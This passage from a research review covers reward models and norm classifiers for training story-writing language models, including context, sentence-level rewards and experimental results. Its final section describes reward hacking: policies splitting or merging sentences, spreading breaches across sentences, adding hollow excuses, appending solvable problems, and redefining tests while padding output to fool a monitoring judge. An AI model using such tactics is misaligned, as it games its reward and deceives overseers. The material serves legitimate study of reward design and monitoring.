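| Separate lists of numbers, combined | 74.88% | 70.97% | 83.00% |
| Reply network, three layers | 76.24% | 74.07% | 84.21% |

The two simpler methods made almost no difference, as in the Wikipedia experiment five years earlier. The reply network scored 1.7 F1 points higher than the classifier that read only the comment. Both scores are averages over ten training runs, and their 95% confidence intervals do not overlap.

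The reply network also helped in some individual cases. In one thread, a user wrote "No u" three replies after a homophobic insult. The annotators labelled this comment abusive because it continued the exchange of insults. The classifier missed it with one or two layers, because information from the insult could not reach the comment, and detected it with three or more. Across the whole dataset, though, classifiers with two to five layers performed about equally well.

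The gain was 3.4 points where context was critical and 2.5 points elsewhere, a small difference given margins of error between 1 and 3 points. If the gain came only from using context to interpret comments, it should be concentrated where context was critical. Some of it may come from the hostility of the thread, because abuse tends to provoke more abuse and a classifier can use that pattern without interpreting the comment. Relying on the pattern improves accuracy on real conversations, but a classifier that did so would penalize a polite reply to an insult if it were used as a reward.

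The annotators marked context as critical almost only for abusive comments, so the middle column roughly measures recall. A classifier could raise this score just by flagging more comments. The classifier without context still got 70.71% of the context-critical comments right. Annotators may have marked context as critical for comments that still contained strong hints of abuse, or the classifier may have learned which topics and phrases usually go with abuse in these communities.

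### When the context is thousands of words long

The longest of these contexts is a few dozen comments, much shorter than many stories. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reward models can use contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel. For each test item, the reward model gets a question, a long text and two answers and must pick the better answer, so random guessing would score 50%.

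The first test covered four generative reward models, which write out a verdict and an explanation. With less than 1,000 tokens of context, most did well, and one was nearly perfect at answering questions about a document. At 4,000 tokens, roughly ten pages, all four fell below 50% accuracy. On a broader set of tasks, accuracy fell less.

| Reward model | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
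|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after extra training | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Tang and colleagues found that models given long inputs often stopped following the required answer format or wrote an explanation that contradicted their verdict, so a score far below 50% does not mean that a model understood the text and preferred the worse answer. Two smaller models scored exactly 0% at 16,000 tokens and above, which suggests that they gave no usable answers. Some models did best at the greatest length, where the items may have been easier, so scores at different lengths are not strictly comparable.

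The researchers fixed much of the problem with further training. They first had a strong model judge the answers using only the relevant parts of a text, then put the irrelevant parts back and trained the reward model to reach the same verdict from the full text. They also trained it to keep its explanations consistent with its verdicts. Qwen3-8B's average score over the six lengths tested rose from 38.4% to 62.1%, while its score on a standard test with short contexts fell from 81.5% to 78.1%.

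Norm classifiers usually output a label or a number, so problems with the answer format would not affect them. Tang and colleagues found that two reward models of this type were already fairly accurate and had only about 2 points to gain from the same training. The benchmark also measures something other than norm judgment, since for most items the better answer is the one that an automatic measure scored higher, for example by its overlap with a reference answer. The results show that a long context window does not guarantee that a reward model will use what is in it, but not how often a model would miss a detail such as a guest's peanut allergy.

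### Current language models as judges

Most of these classifiers are small by present standards, and a large language model can interpret a sarcastic reply or an allergy without being trained on thousands of examples. Researchers could test the effect of context by having a current model judge the same sentences with and without the preceding text, then comparing both sets of judgments with labels from people who read all of it. No published study from 2026 seems to have done this for norms, but several have done something similar.

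*LoSoNA* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models adapt to the norms of a group chat, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro as its judge. The judge receives the conversation, the norm, and examples of messages that follow and break the norm, and decides whether a new message complies. This task is much easier than that of most norm classifiers, because the judge doesn't need to work out which norm applies. The judge always receives the conversation, so we can't tell from its verdicts how much the conversation helped.

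*ToxiREX* used an earlier model, GPT-4o, to label 125,000 Reddit comments in the context of their threads, and had native speakers label almost 3,000 more for testing. Language models did better than chance at inferring what the comments implied, but the paper reports a lot of room for improvement. The task is hard partly because it requires much more than a yes-or-no label, including who the comment is about and what attitude its author takes.

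Specialized moderation models can perform very badly in an unfamiliar setting. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) tested three of them on conversations between therapists and clients. OpenAI's moderation system caught 9% of the inappropriate content, Google's ShieldGemma 3% and Meta's Llama Guard 34%. Each system's average accuracy across appropriate and inappropriate content was between 51% and 53%, compared with 50% for guessing. A Mistral model the researchers trained for this task caught 51% of the inappropriate content and had an average accuracy of 58%. Therapy involves a lot of frank talk about violence and self-harm, so the setting matters a great deal, but the study did not vary how much of the conversation each system received.

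*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) varied the information the models received, but not the conversation. It tested two models, Jev and Laya, that accept written instructions but return only a choice, a probability or a score. In some tests, the models also received the platform's rules, the five most similar earlier cases with the moderators' decisions, or both. The researchers kept the list of possible answers the same when they added the earlier cases, because a shorter list would have made the task easier by itself.

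Earlier cases generally helped Jev choose the right rule and separate harmful posts from harmless ones. They often changed how many posts Laya flagged without making it better at telling the two apart. The same could happen when a norm classifier is given more of a story, so a test of context needs to report false alarms as well as recall, or use ROC AUC.

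## Training experiments that vary how rewards read and divide the text

A classifier that is more accurate when it reads the context will not necessarily train a better policy. The policy writes text unlike the classifier's training examples, and the training algorithm still has to determine which words earned the reward. Researchers can test whether context helps by training models on different versions of the reward. Several have trained models this way, but nearly all varied when the reward arrives or how much text each reward covers. Their scorers read the preceding text in every version, so the results provide little evidence about what context adds.

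### Paying for toxicity after every sentence

Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 100,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text from GPT-2. They compared giving the policy a single reward based on Perspective's score for the finished text with giving it a difference reward after every sentence.

They then sampled four continuations of each test prompt, kept the highest of the four toxicity scores, and averaged these over all the prompts. They also measured perplexity under a larger model, GPT-2 XL. Low perplexity means the model predicts the text well, which is a rough sign of fluency.

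| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| One reward at the end | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| A reward after every sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Giving a reward after every sentence cut toxicity by 58%, compared with 32% for a single reward at the end, and barely changed perplexity. GeDi and DExperts, which use additional models to steer GPT-2 while it writes, both greatly increased perplexity. The trained policies' scores are averages over three runs.

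If the algorithm doesn't discount later rewards, both rewards favour the same finished texts, so the two policies should perform equally well after enough training. The gap therefore suggests that the policy with one final reward had not learned all it could. Its toxicity also fell more slowly during training. Wu and colleagues suggest that a reward after each sentence helps by showing the algorithm where the toxic text is.

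The policy could write at most 48 tokens (about 35 words), enough for two or three sentences, so the difference reward split the final score into only two or three parts. The advantage might be larger in a long story, where it is harder to tell from a single final score which sentence caused a problem. But a long story also has more context that the scorer could get wrong, and this experiment couldn't test that.

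Perspective supplied both the reward and the toxicity scores in the table, and no people rated the text. As in the GPT-2 experiment by Peng and colleagues, the true improvement may be smaller than the measured one, though this might not change which policy did better.

In a second experiment, on question answering, Wu and colleagues trained one policy on separate rewards for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness, and another on a single reward model that predicted which answer people would prefer. People rated the first policy's answer better in 61 of 200 comparisons and worse in 49, with the rest tied. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The first policy had a clearer advantage in completeness, with 39 wins and 19 losses.

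This experiment cannot isolate the effect of giving rewards earlier, because the two policies also learned from different kinds of human label. The preference model picked the better answer only 57.2% of the time, where guessing would score 50%, while the completeness model scored 70.9% on its own comparisons. Some of the first policy's advantage probably came from more accurate rewards.

### Learning sentence scores from preferences between whole responses

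Perspective can score any piece of text, but most reward models learn from people's choices between complete responses. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* presents a way to get sentence scores from such choices without asking anyone to label a sentence:

1. A trained segmenter called SaT divides each response into sentences. Splitting at full stops would fail on decimals and computer code.
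2. The program adds a marker to the end of each sentence, and the reward model scores the text so far at each marker.
3. It subtracts the score at the previous marker to get the new sentence's reward.
4. It multiplies each sentence's reward by a learned weight and adds up the results.
5. Training adjusts the model so that the response people preferred gets the higher total.

The last step uses the Bradley–Terry model to convert the difference between two responses' total scores into the probability that people will prefer one over the other. A 1-point lead gives a probability of 73%. Training evaluates only these predictions about whole responses, so it doesn't test whether the individual sentence scores are right. A developer using this method for norms would need to test separately whether the penalized sentences are the ones that describe breaches.

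The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, trained on 64,000 pairs of responses. On RewardBench, a test of 2,985 pairs in which one response is known to be better, it was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average than a response-level model trained on the same data. It was also better at choosing the best of 32 answers from another model, a task that does not require training that model further.

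The researchers then used the reward model to train a smaller version of Llama, and compared the resulting policy with policies trained in other ways. The language model DeepSeek-V3 judged the policies' answers to the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, a benchmark of everyday requests. Language model judges tend to rate long answers higher, so the benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length. The table shows how often the policy trained on sentence rewards won.

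| Opponent | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1% | 62.0% |
| Policy trained with a response-level model | 58.5% | 51.4% |
| Policy trained with a token-level model | 53.4% | 62.8% |
| Same sentence-level model, total paid at the end | 55.8% | 53.4% |
| Response-level model used to score unfinished text | 76.5% | 59.5% |

Correcting for length removes most of the advantage over the response-level policy. With 805 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the corrected 51.4% runs from roughly 48% to 55%, so the two policies may be equally good. The experiments also used a single fixed random seed, so the variation between training runs is unknown, and the interval doesn't include it.

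The fourth row comes closest to testing the timing of rewards alone. Both policies learned from the same reward model and the same weighted total, but one received the total in parts. That policy won 53.4% of the time after correction, with an interval of roughly 50% to 57%. It also reached a higher reward with the same amount of training. This is consistent with the toxicity experiment, though the effect on answer quality is small at best.

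The poor result in the last row is harder to explain. Errors in scoring unfinished text should cancel when the program adds up the differences, but they don't cancel within each update. A sentence's credit depends on the score just before it, and a model trained only on complete responses may score partial ones almost at random. This noise could slow training so much that the final policy is little better than the starting model.

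Perspective's scores for unfinished text apparently caused no such problem in the experiment by Wu and colleagues. An insult is usually still an insult if the text stops after it, but half an explanation may look like a bad explanation. A norm classifier could fall between these cases. If its input mentions the allergy, it can judge "She stirred two spoonfuls of peanut butter into his soup" as soon as the sentence ends, but the next sentence could reveal that the bowl was for someone else.

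### Units shorter than a sentence

Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, argue that the best unit is a short phrase. They begin a new segment wherever the starting language model is unsure what comes next. After "peanut", for example, "butter" is easy to predict, so the two words would probably stay together. They report that segments averaged about three to seven words at the settings that worked best.

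Yin and colleagues' reward model gives each segment a score that depends on all the text before it, and learns from preferences between whole responses, like the sentence-level model. But it doesn't subtract the previous score, and it averages the segment scores instead of taking a weighted sum. They then used the segment scores to train Phi-3-mini, a language model with 3.8 billion parameters, and compared several units of text. The first two columns come from a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with one from a fixed reference model.

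| Reward | Win rate corrected for length | Win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 18.9% | 14.4% | 1,473 |
| One score for the response | 27.1% | 29.1% | 2,164 |
| Sentences | 25.6% | 32.9% | 2,626 |
| Tokens | 27.8% | 26.5% | 1,940 |
| Short segments | 31.1% | 34.5% | 2,257 |
| Segment model, one score at the end | 27.2% | 28.2% | 2,079 |
| Response-level model, scoring segments | 14.4% | 6.5% | 691 |

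Short segments did best on both measures and on two other benchmarks. Sentence rewards produced the longest answers and a slightly lower corrected score than one reward for the whole response. Yin and colleagues conclude that sentence rewards do not generally improve on a single final reward. That conclusion depends heavily on the corrected score, where the 1.5-point difference could easily be due to chance with 805 prompts. Sentence rewards did slightly better than a single reward on the uncorrected win rate and both other benchmarks.

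The last row shows the same failure as the previous experiment. When Yin and colleagues used a response-level model to score unfinished text, the policy became worse than it had been before training and wrote answers less than half as long. The scores don't cancel here because the program adds up the scores themselves instead of the differences between them. If unfinished text usually gets a negative score, each extra segment usually lowers the total, and the policy can raise its reward by stopping early, which would explain the short answers.

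Other design choices mattered as much as the unit. A segment's typical score depends on where it falls in the response, so Yin and colleagues subtract the average for that position and divide by the usual spread. Without this adjustment, the corrected win rate for short segments fell from 31.1% to 19.6%. They also divide each segment's reward equally among its tokens. Assigning the whole reward to the last token instead lowered the corrected win rate to 26.0%, slightly below the result for one response-level reward. The result of comparing sentences with segments could therefore depend on how researchers adjust the rewards.

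### Dividing one score among the sentences

*S2T-RLHF* needs no new reward model because it estimates each sentence's contribution using an ordinary response-level model. It scores the complete response, then deletes one word from a sentence and scores the whole response again, doing this up to three times per sentence. A rule from bargaining theory turns the estimated effects into shares of the reward, and a small network divides each sentence's share among its tokens.

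The reward model scores only complete responses, so the method avoids the unreliable scores for unfinished text. But it could divide the blame for a breach between an act and the context that makes it wrong. In the peanut story, deleting "peanut" from either the warning or the description of the soup would hide the danger, so both sentences would affect the score. A difference reward would penalize only the sentence about the soup. Penalizing both might teach the policy to avoid stories about allergies as well as stories about poisoning.

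The researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma-2 on a dataset of preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They compared their method with ordinary training on one score and with two methods that divide the score among tokens. ABC, from Chan and colleagues, uses the reward model's attention weights. SCAR uses Shapley values, which divide a total according to each part's average contribution. A larger reward model judged the answers.

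| Compared with | S2T-RLHF won | S2T-RLHF lost |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the response | 51.1% | 39.5% |
| ABC | 48.7% | 43.8% |
| SCAR | 45.8% | 44.1% |

The advantage over a single score was smaller on prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, where the method won 48.4% of comparisons and lost 45.4%. It did slightly worse than ABC there. These prompts are closer than ordinary requests to what a norm classifier is for, but the judge still measured general preference, not whether the text broke a norm.

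The paper's main claim is that dividing the reward by sentence makes training more stable. One measure of stability is how much the training objective changes from step to step. During the first 1,000 steps, this change averaged 0.0113 with one score and 0.0010 with the full method. Between steps 5,000 and 6,000, the averages were 0.0111 and 0.0072. Because this later difference is much smaller and the reported spreads are several times larger than most of these averages, the evidence for greater stability late in training is weak. At a high learning rate, rewards fell below zero under ABC and SCAR and stayed steadier under S2T-RLHF, but the paper presents this as a single illustrative run.

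The method also can't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model fails to detect the allergy and gives a story about poisoning a good score, S2T-RLHF will divide that score among the story's sentences.

### Why the papers disagree about the best unit

The three papers reach different conclusions about using sentences as the unit of reward. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* finds that sentences work better than whole responses or tokens. Yin and colleagues prefer phrases of a few words, and *S2T-RLHF* divides the reward among sentences first and then among tokens.

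The disagreement is partly about what counts as a sentence. Yin and colleagues also split the text at commas, colons, semicolons and line breaks. Their program would cut "When the guest sat down, she served him the soup" at the comma, and the first part describes no act that a reader could judge. The SaT segmenter instead looks for complete sentences. Its quality also seems to matter, since the smallest of three versions gave the worst results.

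The papers also combine scores differently. The sentence-level paper tested averaging its sentence scores without subtraction, as Yin and colleagues do. This version did worse than a response-level model when the marker was at the end of each sentence. Without the marker, it beat the response-level policy 57.6% of the time, or 49.8% after correction for length. If such a small change can reverse the result, none of the papers has strong evidence that one unit is best in general.

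*S2T-RLHF* gives mixed evidence on whether dividing the reward only among sentences helps. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers, the full method beat a sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4% and ordinary training by 53.0% to 36.5%. These margins are similar, so dividing the reward by sentence alone may have added nothing. When a reward model was the judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by only 49.5% to 44.6%, about half its lead over ordinary training under the same judge.

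For norms, each scored unit of text should probably contain a complete act, because a reader cannot tell from "into his soup" alone whether someone broke a norm. None of these experiments tested this, since they measured general helpfulness and preference. Their results consistently show that giving a reward in parts can help a policy learn, as long as the scorer gives sensible scores to incomplete text.

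### Supplying the norm instead of a reward

A policy can also take account of context without any reward. *NORMCRAFT* uses one language model to infer which cultural norms apply to a situation and adds them to the prompt of a second model, the responder, whose parameters don't change. In one example, a user asks for advice about sunscreen, and the norms lead the responder to also suggest appropriate clothing.

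The researchers trained the norm generator on 1,290 examples based on 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. A language model wrote situations for these norms in which nobody had yet acted, someone had followed the norm, or someone had broken it. The generator learned to state the norm in each case. This should help it recognize that a norm applies even when the text describes people breaking it.

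The system was tested on 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark of culturally sensitive requests. Coverage is the share of responses that contain at least one claim matching the benchmark's reference norm.

| What guided the responder | SafeWorld coverage |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 52.4% |
| Fine-tuning on model-written responses | 58.8% |
| Norms from the untrained generator | 72.7% |
| Norms from the untrained generator with three examples in its prompt | 74.1% |
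| Norms from the trained generator | 76.8% |

Stating the norms accounts for most of the improvement, and training the generator adds only 4.1 points. Some of the gain might come from consulting a larger model, since the generator has 9 billion parameters and the responder has 4 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because an untrained generator with only 0.8 billion parameters raised coverage to 63.1%.

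Two people checked the responses to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had written them. They judged coverage to be 51% without guidance, 73% with the trained generator, and 75% with the untrained generator given three examples. The difference between the two generators was well within the margin of error. On another benchmark, CultureBank, the trained generator raised coverage only from 81.3% to 81.6%.

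A response can mention a norm without following it, and these responses give advice instead of telling stories. The results are still relevant to rewards because a norm classifier also has to identify which norm applies, and Emelin and colleagues found that classifiers do better when given the norm. Developers could use a norm generator to generate a norm from the story so far, then give it to the classifier that supplies the reward. A wrong norm would produce a wrong reward, so they would need to test the generator on stories first.

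### The comparison that is missing

No published study seems to have trained the same policy both on norm scores computed with context and on scores computed without it. Peng and colleagues trained GPT-2 only on scores computed without context. Baheti and colleagues selected training replies with classifiers that read the conversation, but did not run a matching version with classifiers that read each reply alone.

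*Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?* (2026) reports the closest experiment, in which a model was trained to avoid certain food ingredients with either a context-blind or a contextual reward, then tested on 100 dishes. The model complied 4.0% of the time before training, 91.7% after training on the context-blind reward, and 3.0% after training on the contextual reward. The contextual figure comes from only two training runs, and the task doesn't involve a norm classifier judging passages. Still, the result suggests that a policy may learn almost nothing from a contextual reward. Researchers who run a similar comparison for norms should therefore check that each policy has learned to raise its own reward before they draw conclusions about context.

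*Behavioral Canaries* (2026), a paper on detecting whether developers have used private documents in training, has a more suitable design. It trains reward models with and without a retrieved document in their input and keeps the prompts otherwise the same. But the policy's access to the document also changes. A test of norm rewards should give every policy the whole prompt and vary only the classifier's input.

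Four versions would be enough to isolate the effect of context:

| Version | What the classifier reads | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No classifier | How often breaches occur without training |
| Isolated | The judged sentence | The effect of an isolated norm reward |
| Context-aware | The prompt, the earlier sentences and the judged sentence | The effect of adding context |
| Wrong context | The judged sentence after the beginning of a different story | Whether a longer input has an effect by itself |

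The three classifiers should start from the same model and learn from the same sentences, labeled by people who have read the passages. Each policy should receive its reward at the end of every sentence, so that reward timing can't explain any difference between the policies. The researchers should also repeat the training with several random seeds.

Half of the prompts could come in pairs that differ in one detail, such as whether a diary belongs to the main character or to her sister. The policy would continue each story for about ten sentences. Comparing the continuations in each pair would show whether the policy behaves differently when the context changes. Because these pairs would contain far more context-sensitive sentences than ordinary fiction, the other half of the prompts should be random story openings, which would show how much context matters in practice.

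Raters who don't know which policy wrote a story should read the prompt and the whole story, then mark every sentence that describes a norm breach. A second group should judge the same sentences individually, without context. An isolated-sentence classifier is most likely to miss the breaches that only the first group finds. Some disagreement between the groups will come from the raters rather than the context, so a third group should repeat the first group's task to measure it.

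The raters should count both breaches and harmless acts that resemble them, such as the main character reading her own diary, because a policy can reduce breaches by generating stories in which no one reads a diary. The researchers should train each version with several weights on the KL penalty, then compare how many harmless acts remain when the policies' stories contain equally few breaches. A context-aware reward is worth using if it preserves more harmless acts than a sentence-level reward does.

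The test would need to be much larger than the GPT-2 experiment, in which people judged 301 science-fiction sentences. Suppose 10% of one policy's stories contain a breach and 7% of another's do. Researchers would need about 1,350 stories from each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, even if the stories were independent.

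## How trained models exploit sentence scores and context

A policy can score better on a norm classifier without describing fewer norm violations. This may have happened in the GPT-2 experiment by Peng and colleagues, where the classifier's count of non-normative sentences fell more than the human raters' count. The ways a policy can do this depend on how the reward combines sentence scores and how much text the classifier receives.

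### Changing the score by moving full stops

When the reward is the mean of the sentence scores, a policy can raise it by splitting harmless sentences, without removing the breach. Say a harmless sentence scores 1 and a breach scores 0. If a man forges a cheque in one sentence of a passage and does harmless things in the other three, the passage gets 0.75. The policy can split "He put on his coat and hat and walked to the bank" into "He put on his coat. He put on his hat. He walked to the bank." Splitting the three harmless sentences into eleven raises the mean to 11/12, or 0.92.

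A reward that subtracts one point for each flagged sentence gives no credit for this, but it encourages the model to merge flagged sentences. "He forged the cheque. He stole his friend's car." scores −2, while "He forged the cheque and stole his friend's car" scores −1.

| Passage | Mean score | Sum of penalties | Minimum score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sentences, one breach | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |
| Same events, harmless sentences split into eleven | 0.92 | −1 | 0 |
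| Four sentences, two breaches | 0.50 | −2 | 0 |
| Same events, both breaches merged into one sentence | 0.67 | −1 | 0 |

When the reward is the lowest sentence score, adding harmless sentences doesn't raise it, and a second breach doesn't reduce it unless it scores lower than the first. The minimum also favours short passages if the classifier makes mistakes. If it wrongly flags 5% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it will flag at least one sentence in 19% of harmless four-sentence passages and in 46% of harmless twelve-sentence ones.

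When sentence scores are summed, the policy's incentive depends on the score of a harmless sentence. If the score is the probability that a sentence breaks no norm, each harmless sentence adds almost a full point, so splitting the same text into more sentences raises the total, for example from about 3 to about 11. If every harmless sentence gets a small penalty, such as −0.02, the policy gets a higher total by stopping early.

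Training a reward model on preferences may not determine whether its reward favors longer or shorter responses. Yin and colleagues average the segment scores when they train their reward model but add them up when they train the policy. Adding the same constant to every segment's score raises the averages of both responses in a pair equally, so the preference data cannot determine the constant. But it changes the sum by the constant times the number of segments, which rewards or punishes length. Their adjustment for a segment's position subtracts a typical score, so it probably removes most of this effect. That may be one reason the policy did so much worse without the adjustment.

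Difference rewards avoid the problem, at least in their total, because the intermediate scores cancel. Moving a full stop raises the total reward only if it raises the whole text's score.

### What happened when step scores trained maths models

The clearest evidence that policies find such loopholes comes from mathematics, where a process reward model scores each step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on these scores. When the reward was the sum of the step scores, training collapsed after about 25 rounds. One model's average on five benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by round 80. The model had learned to write about how to solve problems instead of solving them.

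One nine-step response from the training shows how this happens. The first three steps planned the solution, and the other six carried it out with several mistakes. Each step's credit was its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The planning steps received credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, while all six solution steps received negative credit. Even a solution step with a score of 0.90 received a credit of −0.17 because of the errors after it. The update therefore made planning more likely and solving less likely. A policy that writes stories might similarly learn to write only descriptions of rooms and weather, which rarely score as norm violations, and leave out events.

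Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with an approximation to the minimum, in a method they call PURE. If *r*ᵢ is the score of step *i*, the adjusted score is

*r*ᵢ · exp(−*r*ᵢ / *T*) / (exp(−*r*₁ / *T*) + … + exp(−*r*ₙ / *T*)).

The constant *T* controls how strongly the worst step dominates. At *T* = 0.1, the training value, a step that scores 0.1 below another gets 2.7 times the other's weight. As *T* approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and the other steps get zero. The rule also penalizes steps before the worst one, because they led up to it, but neither rewards nor penalizes steps after it. In the nine-step example, this rule made every step less likely, and the first wrong step's probability fell the most.

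With the new rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 rounds, and the model did about as well as one trained on checked answers. But at about round 270, the policy began to output "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The reward model processes text from left to right, so it gave these outputs high scores without accounting for the lack of a solution after them. A norm classifier has a similar weakness because an empty story breaks no norms.

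Supplying checked answers for about 800 of the 8,000 problems kept training stable. Stories have no correct answers to supply, but human ratings of a tenth of the passages might also keep training stable. Nobody seems to have tested this for norms.

Another failure came from the baseline, the typical score that the training algorithm subtracts from a reward. When Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other responses from every step, a response with more steps lost more, even if its total score was the same. The policy learned to leave out the blank lines that separated steps, so a long answer counted as a single step. A policy trained on sentence scores could do something similar by joining clauses with commas. This would be harder with the segments that Yin and colleagues use, because their boundaries depend on a frozen model's uncertainty rather than on punctuation.

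Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, found both splitting and merging in a single set of experiments. Their reward model writes an explanation and a verdict for each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. One version of the reward was

0.4 × share of steps judged correct + 0.6 × overall verdict.

The policy responded by breaking simple arithmetic into extra steps. Its solution to one problem had 19 steps at round 80 of training and 39 at round 270. This is the same exploit as splitting harmless sentences to raise a mean score. This way of using the verdicts gave the lowest test accuracy of the four the researchers compared.

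In another version, each step received +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps, and the policy put its whole solution into one step. Suppose two solutions are correct, one with a single step that gets a reward of 1 and the other with four steps that get 0.25 each. The algorithm subtracts the average over all five steps, which is 0.4, so the single step ends up with +0.6 and each of the four steps with −0.15. Training therefore favours the solution with fewer steps. Rahman and colleagues gave this reward a weight of only 20%, with the overall verdict making up the rest, and the policy still exploited it.

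These results come from mathematical tasks, so applying them to norms is an inference. The arithmetic is the same for sentence scores as for step scores, but a policy may not exploit it as much. Both papers used a weight of only 0.001 on the KL penalty, which let the policies drift far from their starting models. A stronger penalty would discourage a policy from writing a story in fragments or in one enormous sentence. However, the researchers could detect the failures by checking the answers, while a developer training on norm scores has no equally easy test.

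Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to write one-paragraph biographies of historical figures. The reward combined the number of facts, the share of them that were true, and a quality score from another model. The policy included more facts but a smaller share of true ones, because the extra facts raised the reward more than the errors lowered it. The result shows that a policy will pad a paragraph when the reward rises with the number of facts, but not how common such loopholes are, because the researchers chose this reward for its loophole.

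It is unclear whether splitting a reward into smaller parts makes hacking more or less likely. Wong and colleagues also tried dense rewards on a coding task and reported no clear results. In coding, a dense reward usually means partial credit for passing some of the tests. This is a finer grade, but it still applies to a finished program, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about scoring each sentence of a story.

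### A breach that no single sentence shows

When sentences are scored in isolation, the policy can spread a breach over several sentences that each pass, whether the reward uses the sum, the mean or the minimum of the scores. Instead of "He forged his friend's signature on the cheque", it could write, "He practised the name until it looked right. He wrote it at the bottom of the cheque. His friend would not look at the account until Friday." Readers will recognize a forgery from the sentences together, though none of them has to look like one on its own.

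The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows when this would matter. Suppose a classifier gives −1 to the forgery described in a single sentence and 0 to everything else, including the version spread over several sentences, and the penalty has weight *β* = 0.2. The table below uses invented starting probabilities for two prompts, an ordinary story opening and a request for a story about a forger.

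| Continuation | Ordinary opening, before | Ordinary opening, after | Forger story, before | Forger story, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery in one sentence | 9% | 0.1% | 81% | 2.8% |
| Forgery spread over several sentences | 1% | 1.1% | 9% | 46.0% |
| No forgery | 90% | 98.8% | 10% | 51.2% |

After the ordinary opening, most of the lost probability moves to harmless continuations, and the spread-out forgery becomes only slightly more common. Training still removes most of the breaches, but the classifier misses nearly all of those that remain. When the prompt calls for a forgery, the policy has few harmless alternatives. The classifier's count falls by 97%, from 81 to 2.8 in every 100 stories, but readers would find that the number of stories with a forgery had fallen by only 46%, from 90 to about 49.

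No published experiment seems to show a policy learning to do this, so it remains a conjecture. The gap between the classifier's count and the human count for GPT-2 is not an example, because GPT-2 wrote only one sentence at a time. The shuffled summaries by Zheng, Lapata and Pan show that a text can be misleading even when every fact in it passes a check, but the researchers arranged those texts deliberately rather than training a policy that learned to produce them.

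A graded classifier would narrow the loophole. If it gave each of the three forgery sentences a breach probability of 0.3, their penalties would add up to −0.9, almost as large as the penalty for the single sentence. The passage would score only −0.3 under the mean or the minimum. A sum therefore protects better against models spreading a breach across several sentences, even though it encourages them to merge sentences.

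### Added text that excuses the act

A context-aware classifier can detect the forgery by reading the three sentences together. But it has also learned that permission, self-defence or a medical purpose can make an act acceptable, so the policy can raise its reward by adding signs of these to the text.

Adding context that excuses an act is not always cheating in fiction, because the author decides what is true. If a story states that a character's sister gave permission to read her diary, reading it breaks no norm. The policy exploits the classifier only when the added text leads the classifier to score the act as acceptable but would not convince readers, as in "Her sister would surely have said yes, she told herself. She read the diary."

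No one seems to have trained a policy against a context-aware norm classifier and checked for hollow excuses. Experiments in mathematics and coding show that text placed around a failure can change a scorer's verdict. In Rahman and colleagues' mathematical experiments, the policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then append an unrelated problem that it could solve. The reward model received the whole response, judged the appended problem, and gave a perfect score. With two of the three reward models tested, the average training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 rounds, while accuracy on test problems fell to almost zero. The third model, which was asked only for a verdict on the final answer, resisted the exploit until about round 400 and then failed suddenly. Allowing only one answer per response, with no text after it, blocked the exploit. Stories have no equivalent format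 rule, since any sentence may legitimately follow any other.

Wong and colleagues provide closer evidence from a coding task in which Qwen3-4B could earn the reward by redefining the function that tested its program, so that a wrong program passed. A larger language model judged the output and triggered a penalty when it detected cheating. The policy still learned to cheat in most training runs, and it surrounded the cheating with more text than policies trained without a judge did.

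| Feature of the outputs that cheated | Trained without a judge | Trained with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation after the code | 5% | 29% |
| Printed test cases with labels | 5% | 21% |
| Code that runs the tests on explicit examples | 4% | 11% |
| Code that prints "All tests passed!" | 0% | 2% |

The judge was less accurate on outputs with these features, as we would expect if the policy had learned to make the same act look innocent. However, the correlations with accuracy were only −0.03 to −0.04, so none of these features can explain many of the judge's mistakes. Comments in the code had the strongest correlation, at −0.12, but they became slightly less common under the judge. The policy presumably had other ways to mislead the judge.

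A classifier may miss a norm violation in a long text even when the text offers no excuse for it. Rahman and colleagues found that their reward model had more trouble evaluating solutions as they grew longer, and marked only a few steps as wrong. A context-aware norm classifier might likewise miss a theft in the middle of a long, otherwise peaceful chapter. A trained model could then raise its reward by padding, even if the reward is the minimum sentence score.

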